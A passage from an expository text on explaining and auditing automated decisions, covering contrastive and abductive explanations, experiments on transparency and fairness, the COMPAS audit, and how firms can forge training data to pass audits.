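Both {income} and {gender} are contrastive explanations, but the bank disclosed only {income}. If there are no others, hitting-set duality means that the only abductive explanation is {income, gender}, which would have shown the role of gender. In the earlier loan example, by contrast, the unemployed woman's abductive explanation {employment} does not show the rule against women, but her only contrastive explanation does. An organisation therefore cannot guarantee disclosure by always giving the same kind of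 explanation.

Asher and colleagues argue that the right explanation depends on why the person is asking. A rejected loan applicant may not have known that the bank considers income, or she may have thought that €50,000 was enough. A *fair and adequate* explanation corrects whichever belief was incomplete or mistaken, and also reveals any prejudicial factor that affects her. The bank would therefore have to add that a man with her salary would have succeeded. The explanation should mention only changes within a reasonable distance of her situation, because larger changes would describe somebody else. A solver can find these changes, but it cannot determine what she believed. The bank also has a motive to withhold some of them, so Asher and colleagues model the exchange as a game in which the applicant questions the bank.

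Experiments also give reasons to doubt that explanations lead people to fairer decisions. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) reports three online studies. In one, people thought more highly of a system when they received more information about it, other things being equal. Schöffer warns that a dishonest designer could exploit this to win trust for a bad system. In another study, people tended to view automated decisions more favourably than human ones, though not always for good reasons.

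The third study is the most relevant to auditing. In it, an AI system predicted occupations from short biographies of male and female professors and teachers, and people could override its predictions. Whether they followed or overrode the system varied with whether the explanations disclosed its use of sensitive information such as gender. These differences had opposite effects on the fairness of the final decisions, so disclosure does not simply help people correct an unfair system.

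A mathematical proof would not remove this problem, because people also need to know what follows from the proof. If a reviewer overrode every decision whose explanation included a protected feature, they could reverse an unbiased decision, such as Robin's admission. The reviewer should investigate the rule instead.

### What lies outside the model

A model can apply a fair rule to unfair records. Suppose a company gives a bonus to everyone whose manager has recorded that they met their goals, but one manager records that some women missed goals they actually met. The only explanation of each decision is {goals}, and every decision is universally fair. Neither the model nor its explanations show that these records are false. An auditor would have to compare the records with the employees' work to find out.

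The best-known audit of a criminal-justice algorithm is ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, whose predictions of reoffending American judges were using at the time. As Schöffer recounts, the journalists found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received high risk scores. This finding depended on records of what defendants did after they were scored, which no explanation of a score contains. The company behind COMPAS replied that the system satisfied other measures of fairness, so the records did not settle the dispute about what fairness required.

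An auditor also has to know that the company uses the model the solver examined. A commitment can help if the company later proves, for each decision, that the committed model produced it. But the proof does not show that the company entered the person's data correctly, or that an employee followed the model's decision. The experiments on formal explanation described in earlier sections mostly used models that researchers had trained on public datasets. They are good tests of the methods, but weak evidence of how the methods would work in an organisation where staff, data systems and other software also affect the outcome.

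If the population changes, proofs about the model alone remain true, but group approval rates may change and a constraint learned from old data may become false. If the company retrains the model, the auditor has to repeat all the proofs.

Test data can mislead even when the population stays the same. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows the audit data in advance can forge training data to suit it. One of their models passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy, but was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The proof was valid, but it covered only the audit data. Their remedy is test data independent of both the model and its training data. A solver's proof of fairness through unawareness avoids this attack because it uses no test data, but an auditor who wants to measure accuracy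 or group fairness needs fresh data for each audit.
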